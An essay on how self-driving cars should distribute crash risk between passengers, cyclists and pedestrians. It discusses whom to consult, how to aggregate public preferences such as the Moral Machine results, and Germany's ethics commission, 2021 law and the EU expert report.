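Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral coordinator, who considers only the average, would choose it. Thoma thinks many people would choose to save one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Preferring the safer option despite its lower average is called risk aversion.

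Suppose someone must set a policy for 100 such emergencies. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution that seemed reasonable in one emergency would almost certainly lead to more deaths over a hundred.

Thoma's driving example works in the same way. A car approaches a person stumbling beside the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. An individual might stay in the lane to rule out killing two. But over 100,000 such encounters, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, and the chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7 per cent.

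Engineers usually design a system to get the highest average score on its goals, which makes it risk-neutral. Thoma points out that in doing so they tacitly treat the car as acting for the designer or regulator. She doesn't think that settles the matter, because both answers have drawbacks. If cars copy the caution of individuals, designers will knowingly accept more deaths. If cars follow the designer or regulator, they will make choices their owners would have rejected, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make.

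The case for risk neutrality depends on the encounters being independent, so that bad luck in one place cancels out good luck in another. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistakes, as Waymo's did around school buses. If that software estimated the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes at 0.1 per cent, and it was really 0.2 per cent, about 400 people would die under the policy instead of 200. A regulator might reasonably be cautious about such errors even if she is neutral about ordinary luck.

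Thoma's two main candidates also leave out the people who might be hit. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people in danger would face a 0.1 per cent chance of death if the car stayed in its lane, and about 0.07 per cent if it changed lanes. She would prefer the policy that kills fewer people, even though she is neither a designer nor a regulator. Someone who always drives and never walks might prefer the car to stay in its lane. Asking only owners or only officials would miss both views.

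### People who bear the risk without buying the car

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This gives pedestrians and cyclists a strong claim to be asked. Buyers can compare cars, read about their safety and refuse to buy one, so the market reflects what they want. It gives cyclists no way to object to a car that overtakes them.

The principle is too broad if any effect counts. A taxi driver who loses fares to driverless cars may deserve help or compensation, but the loss gives him no special say in how closely the cars pass cyclists. A person has a stronger claim to be asked when a decision exposes her to physical harm that she can't easily avoid.

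A deeper objection, from Brennan, is that people have a right to govern themselves but no basic right to govern others, and a vote gives them power over others. This counts against letting cyclists dictate the rule, but it counts equally against letting carmakers or their customers do so. It still allows a more modest right to be heard before somebody else decides. A cyclists' group could have the right to see the data, object and receive a reasoned answer without having a veto.

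Children show why being heard should be separate from having a vote. They walk to school among these cars, and they may be harder for a driver or a sensor to see. Democracies still deny them the vote, which Brennan takes as proof that everyone accepts some test of competence. Estlund is inclined to defend the exclusion too, though he admits that it challenges his own argument. A seven-year-old who can't assess a table of crash risks can still say which crossing frightens her. Adults can then argue on her behalf, provided they don't also want the cars to go faster.

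If a company writes its software in California and sells the cars in Brazil, a pedestrian in São Paulo bears more risk from the rule than a Californian who never encounters one of the cars. A consultation limited to the company's home country would therefore ask the wrong people. But somebody in Norway who might visit São Paulo one day has only a weak claim to be asked. Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, argues that designers have to decide whose views to include, because society has no single ethical view for them to discover. National borders are a convenient limit for a consultation, but they don't always match where the cars drive.

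One way to handle small exposures would be to give people a say in proportion to their risk, but a large group at low risk could then outweigh a small group at high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule gives each of a million occasional pedestrians a 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year, and each of a thousand regular cyclists a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each cyclist would get 100 times as much say as each pedestrian, but the pedestrians would still have ten times as much say in total because there are a thousand times as many of them. Giving the most exposed people their own representatives would protect them better.

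### Is asking people a way to do ethics?

In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) rejects the idea of finding out what the public prefers and programming cars accordingly. He attacks the Moral Machine website for treating popular approval as moral permission to decide who dies. In a passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, he compares this to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would like the answer to be. He also complains that the website collected thoughtless preferences, given as if in a computer game.

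Harris thinks the project ignores the law as well. In 1884, an English court ruled that necessity was no defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. Harris sees no reason why carmakers should have a permission that the sailors lacked.

Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a government can regulate cars in advance for crashes that are likely to recur. The law can also change, and in a democracy the public's preferences may legitimately help change it. Condemning a preference just because it conflicts with current law would be circular, since the conflict might equally be a reason to reform the law.

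They accept that majorities can be wrong, but say the same of moral philosophers, whose intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's. They also cite Bonnefon, who explained that the Moral Machine was not meant to settle what cars should do. He thought it unfortunate that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially on questions that divided the specialists.

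Harris is right that 40 million clicks don't make a rule correct, but his comparison with a flat Earth overlooks the right to be consulted. Nobody has a claim to be consulted about the shape of the Earth, because nobody decides it, but people do decide how a car distributes risk, and others have to live with the result. His complaint about thoughtless answers is a fair criticism of the website, but it is also a reason to ask people more carefully.

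His objection about permission is harder to answer. He fears that a poll will seem to give cars permission to kill people outside to save those inside. The Moral Machine's results don't support such a rule, since its visitors slightly favoured pedestrians. But even if they had favoured passengers by a huge margin, they could not have consented to a pedestrian's death on her behalf.

### When most of the voters are old

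Paulo and colleagues accept that some majorities should not get their way. They imagine a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes for cars to spare the old rather than the young. Every voter might be well informed, give the same answer every time and have a good claim to be heard, but the result would still put the other 30 per cent at greater risk because there are fewer of them. If 70 per cent had been young and voted just as selfishly, the rule would have been the opposite, even though the value of each person's life would have been the same.

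Real voters may be less selfish than this, since hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted a car to save elderly people rather than children. But the same problem can arise in less dramatic choices. Suppose 90 of every 100 voters in a town travel by car and ten cycle. The 90 could vote to let cars pass bicycles more closely, save two minutes a day, and win that vote every year.

Paulo and colleagues think a majority's judgement should have a decisive role in public morality when it is not directed against an identifiable minority. They note that new laws in a constitutional democracy must respect fundamental rights. These rights can protect the young or the cyclists when voting does not. Rosebury argues that a majority's view has some moral weight, though not always decisive weight, because every citizen has equal moral standing. Equal standing also limits that weight, because each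 of the ten cyclists counts as much as each of the 90 drivers.

The right must allow some risk, since a right to face none would ban cars altogether. It could forbid rules that increase one group's danger merely for another's convenience, or that select a crash's victims by age. A rule to save the larger number is easier to defend, because it does not determine in advance who will lose, and most people will sometimes be in the larger group and sometimes in the smaller. Even so, it favours bus passengers over people who usually travel alone.

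A subtler way of counting opinions may not remove the need for such rights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer et al., 2023) studies a model in which two groups disagree and a machine follows the average of their reported views. If people misreport these to pull the average their way, the majority gets exactly what it wants whenever the reports settle into a stable pattern. The cyclists would then do no better than if the town had taken a vote.

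## How can the answers be turned into a decision rule?

Even after a regulator decides whom to consult, the people consulted will disagree. Someone has to combine their judgements into one rule for the car, a step known as aggregation.

### Two programs that kill the same number of people

Awad and colleagues give an example with invented numbers. Ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. If self-driving cars replaced them, program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs cut the total from 100 deaths to 20, so total deaths can't be used to choose between them.

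To choose between the programs, someone has to say how much a cyclist's death counts relative to a passenger's. Call this weight *w*, so that if *w* is 2, one cyclist's death counts as much as two passengers' deaths. The weighted death toll is then 15 + 5*w* for program A and 1 + 19*w* for program B. A is better exactly when 15 + 5*w* < 1 + 19*w*, which simplifies to *w* > 1, meaning that a cyclist's death counts more than a passenger's.

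Someone can choose a weight above 1 without believing that cyclists' lives are worth more. She might choose 2 because passengers agreed to travel in the car and cyclists did not. Someone else might choose 0.5 because she thinks a car should give special protection to the people inside it. Suppose the four groups give the weights in this table, which are also invented.

| Group | Weight of a cyclist's death | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better program |
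|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 1 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Developers | 0.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 | B |
| Buyers | 0.5 | 17.5 | 10.5 | B |
| Cyclists | 2 | 25 | 39 | A |

The mean of the four weights is 1.1, which makes A better. But the median, halfway between the two middle weights, is 0.95, which makes B better. A vote would also choose B, by two groups to one, with the ethicists abstaining. If the regulator uses the median instead of the mean, 14 more cyclists and 14 fewer passengers will die, even though the groups' answers are the same.

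The mean also depends on how the regulator words the question. If the groups had instead said how much a passenger's death counts relative to a cyclist's, the same opinions would give weights of 1, 1.11, 2 and 0.5, with a mean of about 1.15 in the passengers' favour, and B would win. Large numbers affect a mean more than small ones do, and the cyclists' strong view is a large number in the first version and a small one in the second. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four weights and takes the fourth root, is about 0.97 for a cyclist's death, and B wins whichever way the question is worded.

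A single weight also can't express every view about the two programs. Compared with ordinary cars, A cuts passengers' deaths by 81 per cent and cyclists' by 75 per cent. B cuts passengers' deaths by 99 per cent and cyclists' by only 5 per cent. An ethicist who thinks every death is equally bad could still prefer A, because it shares the benefits of the new cars more evenly.

### The method is a moral choice too

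*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of aggregation. Moral aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option, as the formula 15 + 5*w* combines two kinds of death. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people, as a regulator does when she averages four weights.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that using social aggregation to make AI do what people collectively want only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, although developers often hope it will spare them the moral argument. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. In the example, suppose the regulator consults commuting cyclists and delivery riders as separate groups, and each gives a weight of 2. The mean rises from 1.1 to 1.28, and the median from 0.95 to 1, which turns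 a win for B into a tie.

The same difficulty arises when only one person judges. Baum and Slavkovik imagine software that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it would protect the child's dignity but suppress a historical document. Leaving it up would preserve the document and keep a public-domain image available, but fail to protect the child's dignity. If the software counts the points in favour, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. But if any serious objection rules an option out, neither option is acceptable, and the software needs a fallback, such as asking a person.

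No method of combining people's judgements into a group decision has every property people might want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for methods that combine rankings of three or more options. Two of his conditions are that the group should prefer one option to another if everyone does, and that its choice between two options should not depend on what people think of a third. Arrow showed that the only methods that always satisfy both make one person a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. A majority vote avoids the problem when there are two programs to choose from, but engineers can write far more than two.

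The regulator therefore has to decide which properties matter most. The mean reflects how strongly people feel, which may seem fair to cyclists, but it also rewards exaggeration. If buyers claimed a weight of 0, the mean would fall to 0.975 and B would win. Cyclists could then raise it to 1.225 by claiming 3. The median would stay at 0.95 in both cases.

The two-group model by Feffer et al. shows that when weights are averaged, a minority can win a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly. Their formula implies that a minority of 30 per cent will get its way in about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all choices, but in only about 13 per cent if they disagree about five choices in six. Taking the median of each weight removes any individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute.

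Feffer et al. also consider drawing one person at random and using that person's weights for everybody. This gives a minority its proportional share of influence on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. It would be a strange way to program a fleet of cars, since one person with unusual views could decide how they treat every cyclist in the country.

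### Learning a rule from the public's choices

Computer scientists have already built a system that averages the public's weights. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. They describe each possible outcome of a crash by 23 features, such as how many girls the car would hit and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Their program estimates how much weight each visitor gives to every feature, based on her choices, and then averages the weights across all visitors. In an emergency, a car would use these averages to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

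If *β* is a visitor's list of weights and *x* is the list of features of an outcome, her score for that outcome is *β·x*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The model allows for some inconsistency in her choices, so the probability that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if *x* scores one point more, it is about 84 per cent.

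The researchers call this a voting system because they proved that, under their model, many common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest average score. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other definitions of a winning outcome, and adds that the process must not reward people for lying or voting several times. The theorem means that once someone has averaged the weights, the regulator doesn't need to worry about which of these rules to use. It doesn't settle the dispute over whether to use the mean or the median when averaging them.

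Noothigattu and colleagues also tested how much information the averaging loses. They compared the system's choices with the results of votes among a sample of individual visitors' models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. This shows that the average represents the visitors' models well, but it doesn't measure how well those models match the visitors' own judgements. In a simulation with artificial voters, the system found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after each voter had made 30 choices and 92.4 per cent after 100, whereas real visitors had made only about 14 choices each.

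The researchers acknowledge more serious limitations. Visitors may have been badly informed or in a hurry. The features include gender and profession, which perhaps should not count, and leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. The researchers intend the system only as a last resort, when a car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

Some of the same researchers worked on a version with better-informed voters. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has to decide which organisations should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared pairs of organisations that could receive it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A city could similarly ask regular cyclists, bus drivers and taxi passengers about passing distances instead of deaths.

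Anyone who does this must not mistake the popularity of a preference for its strength. Another team, led by Freedman, asked 289 online workers to compare kidney patients and used their answers to calculate a weight for each of eight types of patient. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable. Nearly everyone might favour the young patient by a small margin. Moral Machine visitors spared pedestrians over passengers in about 55 per cent of crashes, but this doesn't mean that *w* should be 55/45, or about 1.2. The mistake does limited harm in Freedman's system because the weights only break ties between plans that provide the same number of transplants.

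### Where the weights in driving software come from

Most driving decisions involve small risks rather than certain deaths, and software can give these risks explicit weights too. In the Google patent that Goodall discusses, hitting a pedestrian counts as 20 times as bad as being hit by a truck, but the figures were only illustrations. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the three settings of their planning program to compare the results. Neither the patent's weights nor the program's came from asking the people at risk.

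Noothigattu and colleagues derived their weights from the public's choices between outcomes in which deaths were certain. An engineer whose program plans for risk would need to ask people different questions, such as how much extra danger a passenger should accept to reduce a cyclist's risk of death by one in a million.

Other software may have no list of weights to inspect. Reed Mobility (2023), a transport consultancy, describes a common approach in which an automated driving system learns correct behaviour from repeated exposure to road situations. Human learners also get explicit instructions and bring social skills acquired elsewhere. The consultancy discusses a proposal to make self-driving cars follow "ethical goal functions", which are mathematical descriptions of how society expects them to behave. A regulator could use such a function to look up how a car weighs a cyclist's safety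 against a passenger's, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

### Can a survey show what a car ought to do?

Asking better questions won't satisfy critics who think no survey can answer a moral question. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Few people may be honest, for example, but it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, the fact that most people want a car to spare the young does not mean that the car should.

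Kim and colleagues reject the premise that could fill this gap, that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have, because people often behave badly and whole societies have accepted slavery. If a culture undervalued an ethnic minority, cars programmed to follow its preferences would reproduce that bias. Designers could avoid this by leaving ethnicity out of the survey, as the Moral Machine's designers did, but they would be making their own ethical choice, and the results would no longer describe the culture accurately.

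The objection also applies to ethicists' reactions. Kim and colleagues discuss a project that trained software on the judgements of professional ethicists. We could only know that those judgements are right if we had an independent way to identify correct principles, and then we could use the principles directly.

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks averaging opinions reveals the right answer. The Moral Machine's researchers don't claim this, and they wrote in Behavioral Scientist that people's preferences need not make for wise or just policy. But if people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in how a car distributes it, a regulator has another reason to use a survey, which is to find out what they think. This case for surveys doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone, because the entitlement is a moral premise. That premise is also more modest than the one Kim and colleagues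 reject, because someone can be entitled to a say and still be wrong.

Kim and colleagues propose starting with ethical principles and using observation to apply them. Suppose the principle is that a car should not pass so close that it frightens most cyclists. The "ought" comes from the principle, and a survey of cyclists is used to find the distance. This is a good use of a survey, but it works only when people already agree on the principle, so it doesn't help when they disagree about *w*.

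### Testing public opinion against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose handling such disagreements through Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. Policymakers compare the public's judgements with several moral theories, whereas in standard reflective equilibrium one person reconciles her own principles and judgements. The policymakers don't try to decide which theory is true and are supposed to set their own intuitions aside.

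The process begins with surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries, in which a small group of people study a question before giving their view. Policymakers then check that the participants represent the population, understood the question and had time to think, and discard answers that depend on wording, order or a passing mood. Savulescu and colleagues argue that this screening is not circular, because a regulator can recognise a bias without a moral theory. They say she can see when people have contradicted themselves, and can rely on moral claims nobody seriously disputes, such as that skin colour should not matter.

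Next, the policymakers compare the surviving preferences with the main moral theories. The more theories support a preference, the more it should influence policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject a preference, policymakers should dismiss it, however popular it is. When the theories conflict, public opinion should count for much more. The policy then goes through the normal democratic process, and once the cars are on the road, someone should check that their decisions make ethical sense.

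Savulescu and colleagues try this out on the Moral Machine's results, using utilitarianism, contractualism and Kantianism. In their version of contractualism, people choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians and contractualists would both save the larger group, and the public strongly agrees, so there is a good case for letting this preference shape the rule. All three theories reject gender as a reason to save someone, so the public's preference for saving women should not influence the rule.

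Age is a harder case. Utilitarians would usually save a younger person, who has more life ahead, and contractualists probably would too, at least when the age difference is large. Kantians, as Savulescu and colleagues interpret them, would ignore age. Savulescu and colleagues also cite a survey about which of two infants should get intensive care. Participants favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the difference was only a year or so. Since the theories conflict, the public's view should carry more weight, but Savulescu and colleagues leave the final answer to further research and deliberation.

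They accept the Moral Machine's results as robust partly because visitors with different backgrounds had similar preferences, and because it made no difference whether visitors saw pictures or written descriptions. They should have been stricter about the results on age. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a car to ignore age when given that option, so the public has no clear wish for a rule that favours the young. Policymakers who screened the evidence properly would have to ask the public again before using its opinion to decide whether age should count.

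The preference for people of high status should fail at both stages, so status should not affect the rule. Savulescu and colleagues don't discuss this preference, but their reasoning about gender extends to it easily. Moral Machine visitors favoured executives over homeless people, but when the same visitors could give a more considered answer by setting a slider, they most often chose equality. Kantians would reject the preference as a violation of equal dignity, and contractualists would reject it because anyone might turn out to be the homeless person. A utilitarian could argue that some executives do more good for others, but a car can't measure that, and a rule that counted poor people's lives for less would itself cause harm.

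The same process could help with the passengers and cyclists. None of the three theories clearly supports counting a cyclist's death as half a passenger's, so policymakers might discard the buyers' weight of 0.5. The mean of the other three weights is 1.3, which favours A, and the median is 1, a tie. But the cyclists may have been just as self-interested in choosing a weight of 2. If policymakers discard both, only the ethicists' 1 and the developers' 0.9 remain, and B wins. Policymakers should therefore ask for reasons before discarding any weight. Being a cyclist is not a good reason to count cyclists' deaths double, but a cyclist could instead argue that people should not bear extra risk from a journey they did not choose, which a passenger could also accept.

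Savulescu and colleagues want policymakers to give more weight to what people do than to what they say, which makes sense if a survey is meant to predict behaviour. But someone who votes for a speed limit and then breaks it has not shown that the limit is wrong. Likewise, people who approve of a car that minimises deaths but buy one that protects its passengers may be acting against their own moral view. If policymakers treated purchases as better evidence than stated views, they would be basing policy on self-interest.

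The process is also least definite where policymakers most need it, when some theories support a popular preference and others reject it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready recipe for such cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views, but don't say how much more. Someone must also decide which theories to include. Comparing a preference with three theories is a little like taking a vote, so adding a fourth could change the result.

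### Setting limits before using weights

A simpler design forbids some options and uses weights to choose among the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues' system partly works this way, because it uses the public's weights only when the law doesn't determine the choice.

A legal limit on deaths can protect people from a bad weight, even if nobody agrees what the right weight is. Suppose the law required any new program to at least halve cyclists' deaths. The limit would be 10, which rules out B. Suppose also that engineers develop program C, which would kill 8 passengers and 10 cyclists. With the buyers' weight of 0.5, the weighted death totals are 17.5 for A, 10.5 for B and 13 for C. A regulator who used that weight would therefore have to choose C instead of B, and nine fewer cyclists but seven more passengers would die.

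With Program C, the choice between the mean and the median would also no longer matter, since C has the lowest cost at both weights, 1.1 and 0.95. This is because the engineers found a better option, not because of the limit, as C would have the lowest cost at those weights even without it.

Kim and colleagues object that limits do not justify whatever a machine learns within them. A machine that learns moral norms from people's behaviour is still inferring what people ought to do from what they do. The objection is fair, but it is less serious if every option within the limits is morally acceptable. A regulator can then follow public preference without claiming that it reveals the moral truth, much as a council might let residents choose between two safe designs for a crossing.

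Deciding where to set the limit is harder. A limit of 10 would forbid a program that killed 11 cyclists and no passengers, even though that is fewer deaths than the 18 under C. The regulator cannot forbid all risk to cyclists either, because cars could then never pass them. Any workable limit is therefore another trade-off between passengers and cyclists. This means limits work best for features that a car can ignore, such as gender or status, and are much less helpful for deciding how to divide risk.

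### Giving each group a different task

The designs so far mostly combine every group's answers to the same question. A regulator could instead ask each group for what it can best provide. Developers would estimate how many people each program would kill. Ethicists would test the arguments for different weights. A representative panel of the public would hear both and choose *w*. Cyclists' representatives could then veto a program that put too much of the risk on cyclists.

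This would stop developers' technical knowledge from giving them extra influence over values. In the example, the developers' weight of 0.9 helped pull the median below 1, although knowing about braking systems doesn't make anyone an authority on how much a cyclist's death should count. Their forecasts matter far more, because at the median weight of 0.95, B is better than A if it kills 19 cyclists but worse if it kills 20. Developers should therefore give the panel a range instead of a single number, so that it can see whether the choice depends on a difference too small to predict.

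However, facts and values are hard to separate completely. Developers who report only deaths have already decided to leave out broken legs. They may also miss people who stop cycling because the cars frighten them. If program B frightened half the cyclists into giving up cycling, fewer would die, and the program would look safer. The panel and the cyclists would need the power to ask for other measurements, so they would have to take part before the developers finished their work.

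The veto is the most contentious part. Baum and Slavkovik think there can be good reasons to let certain people block a decision, even for systems that everybody shares. Their examples are a doctor in medical triage and a stakeholder representative. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some matters should be left to individuals whatever the majority wants. But Sen also showed that leaving matters to individuals can conflict with other reasonable conditions, such as never choosing an option when everyone prefers another.

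Vetoes could produce that result here. If buyers also had a veto, cyclists could block B and buyers could block A, leaving ordinary cars on the road. Those cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, so both groups would be worse off than under either program. The regulator could prevent this by deciding in advance which program will go ahead if the groups fail to agree, but the group it favours would then have little reason to compromise. A weaker power might work better. Cyclists could send a program back once, with their reasons, and the regulator would have to publish a reply before approving it. She would then have to address their objections, but a deadlock couldn't keep the more dangerous cars in use.

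## How have governments and AI companies divided the work?

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a single commission of 14 people to write ethical rules for self-driving cars, rather than giving ethicists, developers and the public separate tasks. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, called the commission's rules the world's first ethical guidelines for the technology.

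### Germany's ethics commission

The commission first met in September 2016 and reported in June 2017. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the ministry (BMVI in German), lists the members and their posts. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, was the chair. Three other members were lawyers, two were executives at Daimler and Volkswagen, and two ran institutions for computing and engineering. Another four were a specialist in technology assessment, a professor of business ethics, the director of a humanities institute and a Catholic bishop. The last two were the president of the ADAC, Germany's automobile club, and the head of the national federation of consumer organisations.

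Ethicists and developers therefore both had seats, and the automobile club and the consumer federation could speak for adopters. But none of the 14 members held a post in an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. On their official outings, the members took test drives in manufacturers' experimental cars, so they saw traffic from inside the car. In January 2017 they also heard from outside experts, including several ethicists and a managing director of the car industry's association.

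They still wrote rules that protect people outside it. Under one of the 20 rules, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Under another, the authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable accident, a car must allow damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.

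The ninth rule, on choices between people, strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, which means treating one person's death as acceptable because it saves others. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The last two parts seem to conflict, and the commission tried to reconcile them by distinguishing a policy from a single emergency. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be hurt. If the program reduces everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, even that of the people it will later harm. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But once particular people are in danger, the car must not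 sacrifice one of them to save the rest.

This condition is more demanding than counting deaths. The two invented programs both cut road deaths from 100 to 20, but program A helps passengers and cyclists by similar proportions, while program B does very little for cyclists. A is therefore better by the commission's reasoning, and nobody has to say how much a cyclist's death counts. But an engineer couldn't work out from that reasoning how large a difference between the groups would be acceptable.

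The members could not fully agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Requiring the action that leads to the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study.

They also left some doubt about passengers. They thought it wrong to oblige a car's user to die for others, but ruled that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. A car facing a boulder should therefore not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. It is less clear whether a cyclist in the next lane counts as uninvolved, since she is taking part in traffic too but adds much less danger than a car does.

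### The clash with the public

Sixteen months later, the Moral Machine's researchers published their results. Visitors had strongly favoured the young, which the commission had forbidden cars to do. They were also more inclined to spare a dog than a criminal, although the commission had put every human life above any animal's.

*Survey Polls the World*, a Scientific American article about the results, described the disagreement between the public and the experts as more revealing than any disagreement between countries. It suggested that most respondents might well agree with the experts if they had time to reflect. The philosopher Patrick Lin told the magazine that the project's great value was in finding such disagreements.

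The evidence that reflection would change people's judgements is mixed. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most participants wanted a car to ignore age when the researchers offered that option, but they had no extra time to think. Moral Machine visitors who adjusted the sliders had already spent a few minutes on the subject, and they still tended to favour the young. Nobody seems to have tested whether a few days of study and discussion would change people's minds. If it would, that is a good reason to consult them after they have reflected instead of excluding them.

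Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon's complaint that the commission gave citizens no say. The complaint is strongest on whether to save the greater number of people, because the specialists were divided on this, while in every kind of survey most of the public wants to save more lives. Under Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, public opinion should count most on this question.

The complaint is weaker on age. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), the commission's rules largely reflect the Constitutional Court's positions on human dignity and equality before the law. A majority can't vote those principles away, so a survey could not by itself have overturned the ban on distinguishing people by age. But the minister could have learned from one that many people would need to hear the reasons for the ban.

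The commission gave the public a passive role. Under its twelfth rule, people are entitled to information about new technologies, and an independent body should review the guidance on programming. The members also wrote that decisions about safety and freedom should come from a weighing-up "based on democracy and fundamental rights". In practice, this left parliament to act on the public's behalf.

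### From guidelines to a law

The commission could only advise. In August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, but it took almost four more years to turn some of them into a law on driverless vehicles.

The transport ministry finished its drafts on 27 January 2021. The car industry's association welcomed them in published comments (VDA, 2021) before other ministries had agreed to the text or the justice ministry had checked it. The industry could therefore respond while officials could still change the wording, though this does not show that it got anything changed.

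The government sent its bill to parliament in March, and a parliamentary committee held a public hearing on 3 May. The chair opened the hearing by saying that all parties wanted to use the technology and that the question was how (Bundestag, 2021). By then it was too late to argue that the cars should not be on the road at all. The act took effect on 28 July.

Its section on accidents is much shorter than the commission's rules, as this comparison shows.

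| The commission's rules (2017) | The law (2021) |
|---|---|
| Human life comes before property and animals | Human life has the highest priority |
| No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| No offsetting of victims, though programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No clear rule on numbers |
| People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No such rule for unavoidable accidents |
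| An independent public agency should study what goes wrong | The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks vehicles and can demand data |

According to the Library of Congress's summary of the act, *Germany* (2021), the government wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the requirements for accidents take account of the commission's findings. The ban on weighing age, which 14 appointed experts had recommended, therefore became binding law with the elected parliament's approval. This answers part of Bonnefon's complaint, since citizens can vote out the people who passed the act, though very few people choose a party for its policy on unavoidable collisions.

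The gaps matter to anyone who writes the software. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act doesn't define "personal characteristic". If a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally, it is unclear whether the software may consider who broke the rules. Most people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted it to. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act probably follows the commission in refusing to weigh lives against each other by number, but they want this stated clearly.

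They also argue that the decision belongs to the public sector because companies lack the moral legitimacy to make it. One of them, Christoph Lütge, was the commission's professor of business ethics, so he may be inclined to defend its approach. But the point is sound, because manufacturers have to fill any gap that legislators and courts leave, and they have an interest in protecting their customers and avoiding blame.

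When a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, Waymo's cars in America cross it on their own. Under the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person, possibly far away, who decides whether to allow it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger someone.

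So a person decides in each case whether breaking the law is justified, instead of a programmer deciding in advance. This suits the shuttle buses and delivery vehicles on approved routes that the government had in mind, but it would be harder to manage with a hundred thousand taxis. It also doesn't address conflicts in which every option is legal, such as how fast to approach a crosswalk.

### The European Union's expert report

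The European Commission also turned to experts. It set up an independent group to advise on driverless mobility, and the group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), made 20 recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Bonnefon, the best-known critic of Germany's reliance on specialists, helped to lead the group and was the report's first author.

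*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) summarises two of the European report's recommendations. Recommendation 1 is that self-driving vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving, and recommendation 4 is that regulators should carefully consider when a car may depart from traffic rules. The group also recommended reducing the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users, and handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk. These two recommendations go further than the German rules, which mostly address unavoidable collisions. An engineer deciding how much room a car should give a cyclist can at least tell from the European report that the cyclist's greater vulnerability should count.

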